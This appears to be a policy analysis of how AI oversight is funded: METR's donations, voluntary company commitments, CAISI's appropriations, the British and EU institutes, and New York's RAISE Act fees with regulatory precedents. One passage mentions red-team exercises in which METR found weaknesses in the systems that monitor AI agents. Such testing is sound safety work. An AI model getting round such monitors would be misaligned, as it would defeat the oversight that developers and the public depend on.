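METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Donations fund its work, and it refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies, according to METR's account of its funding. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million. Relying on donations protects METR from the influence of the companies it assesses better than charging them an auditor's fee would. However, donors can lose interest, and one organisation cannot inspect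 every developer.

Anthropic pays its other large partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate models, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum would be $200 million a year, 20 times CAISI's allocation. Yet Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

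Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner is a public official with a legal right to be there, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Only its own promise and the prospect of bad publicity would keep Anthropic from ending the arrangement after a damaging report.

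### How well companies have kept their word

The best attempt to measure compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores all 16 companies on the eight 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was slightly above half. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

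The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed. A company that scored zero for security may protect its weights badly, or it may protect them well and have published nothing about it. The scores are therefore weak evidence of companies' conduct, but they show that the public could not verify most of what some companies had promised.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers' openness, has a similar limit in that some items measure how much a company reveals rather than whether it kept a promise. For example, OpenAI scored zero for explaining how it acquired the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models. Its published description named only broad sources, such as the public internet, partners and users.

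Individual cases are mixed. Anthropic had METR's team in place within five weeks of promising embedded evaluators. OpenAI took two steps that no statute required. It cancelled a model's release in September over safety concerns, according to a BBC report cited by MercoPress, and its *Pacing our model development* states that the company's largest planned run of one kind of training is on hold.

OpenAI also pledged a fifth of its computing power to safety work, but Jan Leike, formerly one of its leading safety researchers, said it did not deliver. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Altman repeated the pledge in 2024. An outsider would need the company's internal records to check whether it kept the pledge.

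Anthropic's safety policy is the clearest example of a voluntary commitment that changed. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels and committed Anthropic to defining level 4 before any model reached level 3, so that it would always know what the next stage of danger looked like. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without having defined level 4 in the detail it had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy's main version history did not mention the dropped commitment, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old scheme and that its current policy did contain level 4 thresholds.

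Anthropic has issued seven more versions since that first one (Anthropic, 2023), including four between February and May 2026. Some revision is sensible in a field that moves this fast. But a reader who wants to know what Anthropic has promised must now compare eight documents, which few people will do.

### Speed, expertise and the pressure of competition

Voluntary commitments can take effect faster than statutes. Anthropic admitted METR's team a month after Amodei's essay, whereas the audit requirement Illinois passed in 2026 will not apply until 2028. Developers also know more about their models than legislators do, and can change a test as soon as a new model makes it obsolete. In two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, METR's researchers used voluntary access to find new weaknesses in the systems that monitor the companies' own agents. A government inspector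 would have needed legal authority to get the same access, and the company might have resisted.

The usual reply is that a company that keeps its promise loses business to competitors that break theirs. Suppose two developers each promise to test every model for four weeks before release. If one skips the tests while the other waits, it takes $100 million of business from the other.

| | B waits | B skips the tests |
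|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | Neither gains | A loses $100 million, B gains it |
| **A skips the tests** | A gains $100 million, B loses it | Neither gains |

When two developers compete, each does better by skipping testing, whatever the other does. If both skip it, neither gains any business, and nobody has tested the models. OpenAI acknowledged this pressure in its April 2025 framework, which reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

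The example leaves out reputation, staff who would resign, and customers who prefer a careful supplier. These help explain why companies keep many of their promises, but they matter less when outsiders cannot see a breach.

A law can remove the temptation by binding both developers, but fines as small as New York's would barely change the numbers in the table. A law also lets rivals slow down together without breaking competition rules. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

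### Turning promises into law

The accord and New York's RAISE Act cover similar ground with very different force.

| | White House accord | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Six signatories | Every frontier developer active in the state, with most duties on large ones |
| Content | Four layers of control, which each company designs | Framework, release reports, internal-risk summaries, incident reports |
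| Changes | No rule on notice | New framework and reasons public within 30 days |
| Checking | External auditor and board committee | State office reviews filings; no compulsory audit |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Money | No funding terms | Large developers pay the office's costs |

The law is stronger than voluntary commitments on everything except verification. Coverage matters because a company can decline to make a voluntary commitment. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments.

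New York's legislators found the voluntary disclosures inconsistent and insufficient, so they required large developers to write frameworks and follow them. The New York State Senate text also forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, so customers and people who live near a data centre cannot enforce the company's promises.

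Anthropic's dropped commitment shows the limits of this method. If the Act had applied in 2025, and Anthropic's framework had still included the promise to define level 4 when the company released Claude Opus 4, the attorney general could have sought a penalty. But Anthropic had revised its policy seven months before the release, and the Act would have allowed that. Anthropic would have had to publish and justify the change, which would have made it harder to overlook.

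Writing voluntary commitments into law could also strengthen checks on developers. The accord's signatories accepted that codifying their commitments may make sense "over time", and the FRONTIER Act would require audits. According to Crowell & Moring, California has enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. A statute could give evaluators the rights METR negotiated with Anthropic, including the rights to publish and to contest redactions, and apply them to developers that haven't invited any evaluators.

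Pledges that never enter a framework are harder to enforce. New York's law would not bind OpenAI to Altman's promise of employee-like access unless the company wrote it into its framework. Consumer law may sometimes apply to such pledges, because misleading the public about a company's conduct can be a deceptive practice. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies on such grounds, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and is likely to demand documents and executives' testimony. The commission would still have to show that a statement was deceptive, which is difficult when a company made a promise sincerely and later changed its mind.

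## Paying for oversight from public budgets

A legislature can impose a duty on developers that lasts for decades, but it usually decides every year how much to spend on enforcement. Taxpayers fund CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office through budgets in which frontier AI is a very small item.

### How an appropriation reaches an office

In the United States, Congress normally passes two laws to fund a federal office. An authorisation law creates the office, sets its tasks and states how much money it may later receive. An appropriation law then grants the money, usually for a fiscal year that begins on 1 October. The White House budget office releases the money to the department, which passes it down to the office. CAISI's money goes through the Commerce Department and then NIST, the standards institute that CAISI is part of.

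Congress may authorise a sum for an oversight office and then appropriate less or nothing. If Congress misses the October budget deadline, it usually passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's spending, so an office whose work has doubled gets no more money. If it doesn't pass a stopgap either, most of the staff may have to stop work. A hiring freeze can stop an office from filling posts it has the money for. The administration can also change the office's priorities without changing its budget.

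### CAISI's three years at $10 million

CAISI received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. For 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million to set up the institute while cutting NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%, FedScoop reported, and it turned down two representatives' request for another $10 million. For 2025, it passed a full-year stopgap that kept most accounts in the same spending bill at their 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

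In January, three months into the 2026 fiscal year, lawmakers published a new agreement for that year's budget. The accompanying statement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million to CAISI, so CAISI has no guaranteed minimum. NIST's total budget rose by $392 million that year.

CAISI has received some money from outside its yearly allocation. In July 2024 the federal agency GSA, which hosts the Technology Modernization Fund, announced $10 million from the fund for the institute's growth (GSA, 2024). Transformer describes this as a loan split across two years and puts CAISI's real funding in 2026 at about $15 million. The fund itself is not secure, since Congress had to extend it in September's stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

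H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), is Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law. It would double the allocation, authorising $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. At the House Science Committee's meeting in June, Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody could yet know the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer explains that a House rule limits such bills to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0.

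| Sum for CAISI | What it is | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Maximum allocation for fiscal 2026 | Continues under the stopgap |
| About $15 million | The allocation plus half the modernization money | Temporary |
| $20 million a year | Authorisation in H.R. 9363 | Approved by committee in June 2026 |
| $100 million a year | Obernolte's estimate of the need | Amendment withdrawn |

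The $100 million is a legislator's estimate, and Obernolte has not published a costing. The figure is at least plausible, since it is slightly more than Britain spends on its institute.

A law would make it harder for a new president to abolish CAISI. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Obernolte told a hearing in January it was "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency. Yet the bill's June text would expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed it in early 2027, CAISI's legal basis would lapse in early 2032, partway through the last year for which the bill authorises money. The bill also gives CAISI no power to regulate. It forbids any federal or state authority from using what a developer shares with CAISI to regulate the related activity, so the test results Congress pays for might be of little use to an enforcer.

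### The budget in December 2026

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a full-year budget. President Trump signed a stopgap on 2 September that lasts until 11 December (The Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline*, 2026). In late November, Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) described the talks as deadlocked and a shutdown as increasingly possible. The White House budget office has since prepared for an extension to 31 March, and Representative Joe Courtney said on 5 December that Congress would probably extend the stopgap into March (Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*).

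Congress can exempt an agency from last year's spending level by granting an exception, which budget officials call an anomaly. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists the main anomalies the White House wants. The list includes money for NASA's Moon programme, submarines and missile defence, but not for CAISI.

Congress has not yet settled the full-year bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends a total of $81.06 billion. Its summary supports AI research at NIST and elsewhere but gives no amount for CAISI. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* totals $77.34 billion, $670 million less than in 2026. The two chambers therefore have to settle a difference of $3.7 billion. CAISI's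 $10 million is about one eight-thousandth of the Senate's total. Increasing such a small item would cost little, but few negotiators have a reason to fight for it.

Even a budget increase could be hard to use well if it came late in the year. Suppose the stopgap runs to the end of March and Congress then gives CAISI $20 million for the full year. CAISI would have spent about $5 million in the first six months and would have $15 million for the other six, a rate of $30 million a year. If it hired permanent staff at that rate, a $20 million annual budget couldn't keep paying them. It would do better to buy computing power, or to carry some of the money over if the law allowed.

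### Pay, recruitment and the cost of a good test

CAISI can hire only as many people as its budget allows, and government pay also limits whom it can attract. According to FedScoop, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the July hearing that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years of public service between other jobs. H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary set pay for some experts outside the normal civil service scales, up to the Vice President's salary, but the June text allows only 15 such appointments. Obernolte proposed lifting the limit, then withdrew that amendment too.

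If an expert costs $400,000 a year, including benefits and a secure office, CAISI could employ 25 with its $10 million and have nothing left for computing. With $100 million, it could employ 100 and have $60 million left.

Testers need enough computing power because cheap tests can give the wrong answer. Britain's institute warned in July that low-budget tests may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a network in an hour might succeed in a week. An underfunded tester is therefore likely to report that a model is safer than it is, while a well-funded attacker might discover what it can do.

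Low pay has not kept all skilled people out of government. Transformer writes that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on alignment at OpenAI. But CAISI has lost staff, and it now competes for testers with well-funded non-profits such as METR as well as with developers. Tours of duty for industry staff would bring in current knowledge, though people who expect to return to the industry may hesitate to offend a future employer.

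### New priorities on the same budget

The largest changes at CAISI in 2026 did not require a vote on its budget. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of hostility towards Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the office still had no permanent head and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. An earlier Reuters report, carried by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, described a plan to move three senior officials there. A White House official said the reason was trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department.

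Some people told the Associated Press that the move could give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. It could also let political staff soften or suppress unwelcome findings. Taxpayers paid the same $10 million for the office, but it now tells them much less about what it finds.

### Britain and the European Union

The British institute received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, enough for more than three years at its present budget of about £66 million. The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of that budget, while Transformer puts CAISI's funding at slightly more than a sixth of the British institute's. Transformer's figure is higher because it includes the modernization money.

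In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million for the institute without saying how many years the money must cover. Spread over three years, the money would raise the yearly budget to about £106 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* noted that the increase followed security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

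British funding carries political risk too. In July, Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the institute's parent department and moved its work to a larger one. Computer Weekly quoted Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warning that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, the equivalent of three generations of frontier models. The institute still got its increase three months later. A British government with a majority can usually pass its own budget, whereas an American increase needs the agreement of both chambers of Congress and the president.

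The EU AI Office is harder to compare because it draws on the EU's general budget and good figures for its spending on frontier models are scarce. It has much more legal work than the other two, because it has to read developers' reports, investigate breaches and prepare cases that could end in large fines. The proposal for its enforcement unit would give it 100 people, roughly as many as the technical staff the British institute has for testing and research alone.

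| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | $10 million a year, plus temporary modernization money | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British total | More than 100 technical staff | 100 proposed for the enforcement unit |
| Main tasks | Voluntary tests, technical guidelines, assessments of foreign models | Tests before release, research, methods of reducing risk | Supervising compliance with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
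| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand information; the Commission can fine |

The British staff figures come from the annual accounts of DSIT, the disbanded department, which also record that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. CAISI has completed more evaluations than that with far less money, but the totals are a poor measure of efficiency because the two offices count different things, and one evaluation may take an afternoon while another takes several weeks.

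### New York's mixed model

New York is combining public money with donations. Its Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. Governor Kathy Hochul's administration announced the initiative in January 2026 and launched the centre in November. New York's $10.4 million for implementing the RAISE Act is separate.

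A university can pay researchers more flexibly than a state department can, and it can train future testers. Donations also let the centre buy equipment without waiting for a yearly budget. But capital funding usually pays for buildings and computers, which are of little use without staff. Spread over five years, $55 million would come to $11 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's allocation, and over ten years it would come to about half that allocation. The state has not said how much of the money came from donors, so outsiders can't judge how much the centre will depend on them.

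The arrangement would work best if the state paid for the centre's reviews of developers' frameworks and donors paid for equipment and research. The centre could then examine a developer's framework without risking the reviewers' salaries, even if a donor had invested in that developer. New York should also publish the donors' names and the conditions of their gifts.

### Whether taxpayers should pay

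General funding partly protects an overseer from the companies it examines. A developer that dislikes CAISI's findings can still hire its staff, withdraw from a voluntary agreement or lobby Congress. OpenAI, however, has lobbied for CAISI to get more money, the Associated Press reports. The removal of Burns suggests that an overseer needs political independence as well as independence from industry, because an official paid by the Treasury can still lose the job for a past connection with a company the White House dislikes.

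Legislators can protect an office as well as neglect it. The administration proposed cutting $150 million from NIST's research and standards work for fiscal 2026, and Congress refused, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* describes similar refusals elsewhere, including the rejection of a 57% cut to the National Science Foundation. Members of Congress also asked in August why CAISI had stopped publishing. However, they have few good ways to use the budget to insist on an answer, because withholding money from CAISI would mostly reduce its testing.

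The best argument for public funding is that some oversight benefits everyone and concerns no particular company that a government could charge. H.R. 9363, for example, would have CAISI evaluate models from foreign adversaries and compare them with American ones, and it would be odd to charge OpenAI for tests of DeepSeek's models. The AI Security Institute has found that recent open models from China perform about as well at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than in most of 2025.

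The argument for public funding is weaker for routine supervision. Five companies create the cost of reading their reports and investigating their incidents, and this work can't wait for Congress to settle disputes over unrelated spending. Faivre and Cen consider much of the capacity for overseeing AI underfunded and suggest a tax on the industry as a steadier source of money.

Congress could also make general funding steadier, without changing who pays, by letting CAISI spend each appropriation over several years. Congress already does this for other parts of the Commerce Department. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill (2026) would give the bureau that administers export controls $414 million, of which $94 million would remain available until spent. With the same arrangement, CAISI could offer experts contracts that outlast a stopgap funding bill, though it would still need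 enough money to pay them.

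## Fees charged to the companies being overseen

New York law requires large frontier developers to pay for routine supervision. Section 1428 of the RAISE Act directs the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which houses DIGIT, to charge them "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' announcement, presents this as one of the law's strengths, describing a dedicated office "funded by fees on developers themselves".

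### What a developer owes

Paying the share, like filing the disclosure statement, is a condition of operating in New York. If a developer fails to pay on time, DIGIT can hold a hearing and then levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed", on top of any other penalty. The New York State Senate text leaves it unclear whether that amount is a second payment or the original debt, so a developer that ignored a $2 million bill might end up paying $4 million or only $2 million. In the second case, it would lose nothing by paying a year late, since the section does not mention interest. The penalty for failing to file the disclosure statement is $1,000 a day.

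The ban on operating is a much bigger threat, but it would be awkward to enforce. DFS licenses banks and insurers, and can suspend a licence if a payment is 30 days late. The licence then ends automatically after another 90 days unless the company pays or the department grants an extension. AI developers have no such licence, so the state would probably have to ask a court to stop the developer, and a judge might be reluctant to cut off a product with millions of users over an unpaid bill. Companies of this size will presumably pay.

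The fee may not cover the full cost of enforcement. It pays for "administering" the Act's obligations, which clearly includes running the registration portal and reading reports, but less clearly includes taking developers to court. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a new unit on 17 November to enforce this and other AI safety laws. If the department does not bill developers for that unit, taxpayers will fund the lawsuits.

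Finance.ua reports that the state budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the Act. That figure is a reasonable basis for estimating what a developer might pay, though some of the computer costs will not recur. The fee relieves taxpayers of the cost, but DIGIT still depends on the legislature's yearly budget, because New York's constitution allows payments from the state treasury only under an appropriation.

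### Dividing $10.4 million

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but section 1428 doesn't specify in proportion to what. A New York law on motor insurance, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 317*, charges insurers pro rata "in proportion to the premiums" they report. The general law on DFS's costs, in the New York State Senate's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* (2022), also bills insurers in proportion to premiums, but lets the head of the department choose whatever proportions are "just and reasonable" for banks and cryptocurrency firms. Section 1428 contains neither provision, so either DIGIT will have to set a method by rule or DFS will have to choose one when it sends the bills.

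The method of dividing fees matters a good deal to smaller companies. Suppose three developers have revenues of $400 billion, $30 billion and $1 billion. The table shows six ways to divide $10.4 million among them. The figures for models, compute and staff hours are invented.

| Basis | Ratio assumed | $400 billion firm | $30 billion firm | $1 billion firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 : 1 : 1 | $3.47 million | $3.47 million | $3.47 million |
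| Revenue | 400 : 30 : 1 | $9.65 million | $0.72 million | $0.02 million |
| Models released | 4 : 5 : 1 | $4.16 million | $5.20 million | $1.04 million |
| Training compute | 16 : 12 : 1 | $5.74 million | $4.30 million | $0.36 million |
| Hours of supervision | 2 : 5 : 3 | $2.08 million | $5.20 million | $3.12 million |
| DFS's cryptocurrency method | See below | $5.13 million | $3.26 million | $2.01 million |

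Equal shares would cost the smallest firm about 0.35% of its revenue and the largest less than 0.001%. A company whose revenue rose one dollar past the $500 million threshold would also owe millions. Equal shares are hard to call "pro rata" in the ordinary sense, unless the department counts each registered company as one unit.

Revenue is the easiest measure to check, and it tracks ability to pay. But if DFS used the revenue of the whole corporate group, as the Act does to define a large developer, the fee for a company such as Google would depend mostly on its advertising revenue. In the example, the largest firm pays 93% of the bill whether or not it causes 93% of the work.

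Basing fees on the number of models requires a rule on when a refined version counts as a new model, and developers would have some reason to bundle their releases. Basing them on compute is closer to the reason for regulating these companies. However, the state would have to rely on the developers' own figures, and if it published each company's share of the fees, rivals could estimate each other's compute use.

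Charging by the hour matches the fee to the cost most closely, but it also means that a developer reporting an incident will pay for the investigation. If two officials spend five weeks on a report at $150 an hour, the bill is $60,000. That would hardly deter OpenAI from reporting, since it has stronger reasons than the fee to keep an incident quiet, but it makes little sense to charge companies for information the state wants.

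### The method DFS already uses for cryptocurrency firms

The department's existing rules are the best guide to how it will treat AI developers. It began licensing cryptocurrency businesses in 2015, but state law did not provide for charging them until it was amended in 2022, according to Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*. The RAISE Act avoids that gap by creating the duty and the fee together.

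Under the cryptocurrency rule, which Justia reproduces, the department adds up the hours its staff spend supervising licensees and charges for them at an hourly rate. It divides half of the hours according to the value of the currency each firm holds for customers, and half according to the number of transactions. For each measure, it sorts firms into small, medium and large. The large firms together bear 60% of the hours, the medium ones 30% and the small ones 10%. The department splits any costs the hours do not cover, such as the cost of examinations, equally among all licensees.

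In the table, hours are assumed to account for 60% of the $10.4 million, or $6.24 million, and each of the three developers is assumed to fall in a different size group on both measures. The largest pays $3.74 million for hours plus a third of the remaining $4.16 million, for a total of $5.13 million. This is a sensible compromise between splitting the fees equally and splitting them by revenue.

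Dividing the cost by size group can charge a smaller company more than its larger rivals when there are few companies. Suppose five developers count as large and one as medium. The five share 60% of the cost of the hours, about $0.75 million each, while the medium one pays 30% on its own, $1.87 million, or two and a half times as much as each larger rival. DFS should avoid this by replacing the size groups with a sliding scale, since California's similar definition probably covers only five to eight companies.

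The department could copy its billing timetable without any such trouble. Arnold & Porter (2023), a law firm, explains that cryptocurrency firms receive a bill each quarter for about 25% of the estimated annual cost, then a fifth bill that corrects the estimate. A developer responsible for 25% of DIGIT's costs would pay $650,000 each quarter. If costs were lower than estimated, it would get a credit.

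Under the New York State Senate text, DFS charges insurers, banks and cryptocurrency firms for operating expenses that its specific assessments do not cover. Read literally, the text could make these firms pay any of the AI office's costs that developers don't. A bank would have good grounds to object to funding the oversight of OpenAI.

### Lessons from nuclear power, tobacco and online platforms

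The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has relied on fees for far longer. A 2019 law requires it to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. In recent years it has recovered about $800 million of a budget of just under $1 billion. Some of the money comes from charges for work on a particular company's application or inspection, at $318 an hour in fiscal 2025. Most comes from annual fees, which are about $5 million for each power reactor.

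When reactors closed, the commission's fixed costs did not fall proportionately, so the remaining plants faced higher annual fees, and Congress capped the annual fee per reactor. New York could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the department split its costs among firms in proportion to revenue and the $400 billion firm in the example left the state, the $30 billion firm's bill would rise from $0.72 million to about $10.1 million. That firm would then have a strong reason to lobby for a smaller office.

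Critics also complain that, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges by the hour, a slow review costs the applicant more and brings the regulator more money. In 2024 Congress cut the hourly rate for applicants developing advanced reactors by more than half. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to set deadlines for its reviews and enforce them by capping the hourly fees it can recover. A cap removes any financial incentive to work slowly, but the commission loses money on an application that needs more time.

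The 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco instead fixed the total fees in dollars for each year, divided them among classes of product such as cigarettes and cigars, and then divided each class's portion by market share. The total reached $712 million in fiscal 2019, and the law made no allowance for inflation after that. It also didn't charge makers of e-cigarettes, which later took up much of the FDA's time, and for years the agency asked Congress to make those companies contribute. A fee law that listed only today's types of AI developer could likewise miss companies that need oversight later. New York's charge for "all direct and indirect costs" adapts more easily. Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could investigate a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and if that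 work became part of the Act, the same clause could cover its cost.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, charges the largest platforms and search engines for the Commission's supervision. The fees for 2023 totalled about €45 million. The Commission divides the total mainly by number of users, but no company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. Meta objected that this left profitable companies to cover the cost of supervising unprofitable ones, which could be as large and take as much work to supervise. The objection would be stronger in AI, where a developer may spend everything it earns on computing and report losses for years, so revenue is a better basis for a cap than profit.

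Meta and TikTok challenged the 2023 fee in court, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in the decisions charging each company. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it beforehand in a delegated act, a form of legislation to which Parliament and the member states can object. The court found no fault with the duty to pay, and it left the decisions in effect temporarily so that the Commission could adopt the method in a delegated act.

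That is the most useful precedent for New York. If DFS chose a meaning for "pro rata" and printed it on the first bills, a developer could argue that the department had made a general rule without the public notice that New York's administrative law requires. A formal rule would take several months but be much harder to overturn, and companies could point out oddities such as the one in the size groups before anyone had to pay.

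### Fee authority that expires

The authority to charge a fee can also expire. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the US Environmental Protection Agency charge chemical companies for part of the cost of reviewing their products, but that authority was due to end with the 2026 fiscal year. The fees the agency set in 2024 include $37,000 for an ordinary notice of a new chemical and nearly $4.3 million for a full risk evaluation that the agency starts.

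In early 2026 both chambers of Congress held hearings on draft bills that would have renewed the EPA's authority to charge TSCA fees and made wider changes to the law. With the midterm elections approaching, Congress put the changes off. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, explains that September's stopgap funding law extended the fees only until its own expiry on 11 December. One of the main attractions of fees is that they don't depend on the yearly budget fight, but these now do. If the next stopgap left out the clause on fees, the agency would lose the income even if Congress kept the rest of the government funded.

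Expiry dates make legislators reconsider whether the charge is fair and whether the regulator is spending the money well, but they also give the companies that pay a regular opportunity to ask for concessions. Section 1428 has no expiry date, so New York's developers would have to persuade the legislature to repeal it.

### The line between a fee and a tax

Courts look more at what a charge is for and who pays it than at its name. In *San Juan Cellular* (1992), a case about a charge on a telephone company in Puerto Rico, a federal appeals court contrasted a classic tax, which a legislature imposes on many people to raise money for general purposes, with a classic regulatory fee, which an agency imposes on the companies it regulates, often to cover the cost of regulating them. Most disputed charges fall between the two, and the court gave the most weight to how the government uses the money.

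New York's assessment is much closer to a fee than to a tax, because a small group of companies pays it and the proceeds can cover only the cost of administering the Act. It would become more like a tax if the department used it to cover unrelated overheads or AI education in schools. New York's highest court made a similar distinction in 1976, in a case where a village had billed a synagogue for handling its zoning application. The court held that such fees must be reasonably necessary for the regulation concerned and must not pay for general government.

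Whether a charge counts as a fee or a tax affects who may set the amount. A state agency can set a fee based on its costs, while the power to tax belongs to the legislature. The classification also affects where a company can sue, because a federal statute generally keeps challenges to state taxes out of federal court. A developer would therefore call New York's charge a fee if it wanted a federal judge to block it, and a tax if it wanted to argue that the state's Department of Financial Services had no power to set it.

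Federal agencies have a general power to charge for services, but the Supreme Court read it narrowly in two cases in 1974. An agency can use it to bill a company for something of value that the company receives, but not to spread the cost of supervision across a whole industry. CAISI could perhaps charge a developer for a test the developer had requested, but Congress would have to pass a law before CAISI could bill OpenAI and Google for a share of its yearly budget.

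Congress has charged companies in other industries for their own oversight, and the Supreme Court has upheld the practice. A 1980s law required the Transportation Department to fund its pipeline safety programme by charging pipeline operators. It listed the measures the department could use to set the charges, including miles of pipeline and revenue, and limited the total to 105% of the programme's appropriation. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the court upheld the charge and found that the same rules apply to letting an agency set the amount whether the charge is a fee or a tax. In 2025 it upheld telephone company charges that had no fixed dollar limit. The pipeline law remains a good model for an AI fee because it settles in two sentences what section 1428 leaves open.

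A tax can be easier to get through Congress than regulation. Faivre and Cen point out that major fiscal bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most regulation needs enough votes to overcome a filibuster. But reconciliation rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so Congress could use the procedure to raise money for an overseer much more easily than to give the overseer powers.

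### Whether paying the regulator weakens it

The usual objection to fees is that an agency funded by the industry it oversees may come to serve that industry, a problem known as regulatory capture. One American example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the savings banks it oversaw. A bank that disliked its regulator could switch to another by changing its charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the office in 2007. Washington Mutual, which supplied between 12 and 15% of the office's revenue according to a Senate investigation, collapsed in 2008 after years of lenient supervision. Congress abolished the office soon afterwards.

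Relying on fees was dangerous for the savings bank regulator because the companies paying them could leave. AI developers can leave New York's oversight less easily, because New York's Act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. Moving an office to Texas would not exempt a developer, and few would give up their New York customers to save a few million dollars. The competing private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be closer to the savings bank regulator's position.

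Researchers have studied drug fees much more closely. Under a 1992 law, a company pays the FDA a fee when it applies for approval of a new drug. In fiscal 2026 the fee was about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data. The company also pays about $442,000 a year for each approved product the law covers. Fees now supply roughly two-thirds of the money for the FDA's work on human drugs. In return, the agency promised to meet deadlines, such as completing most standard reviews within ten months of accepting the application. Before the law, reviews often took more than two years.

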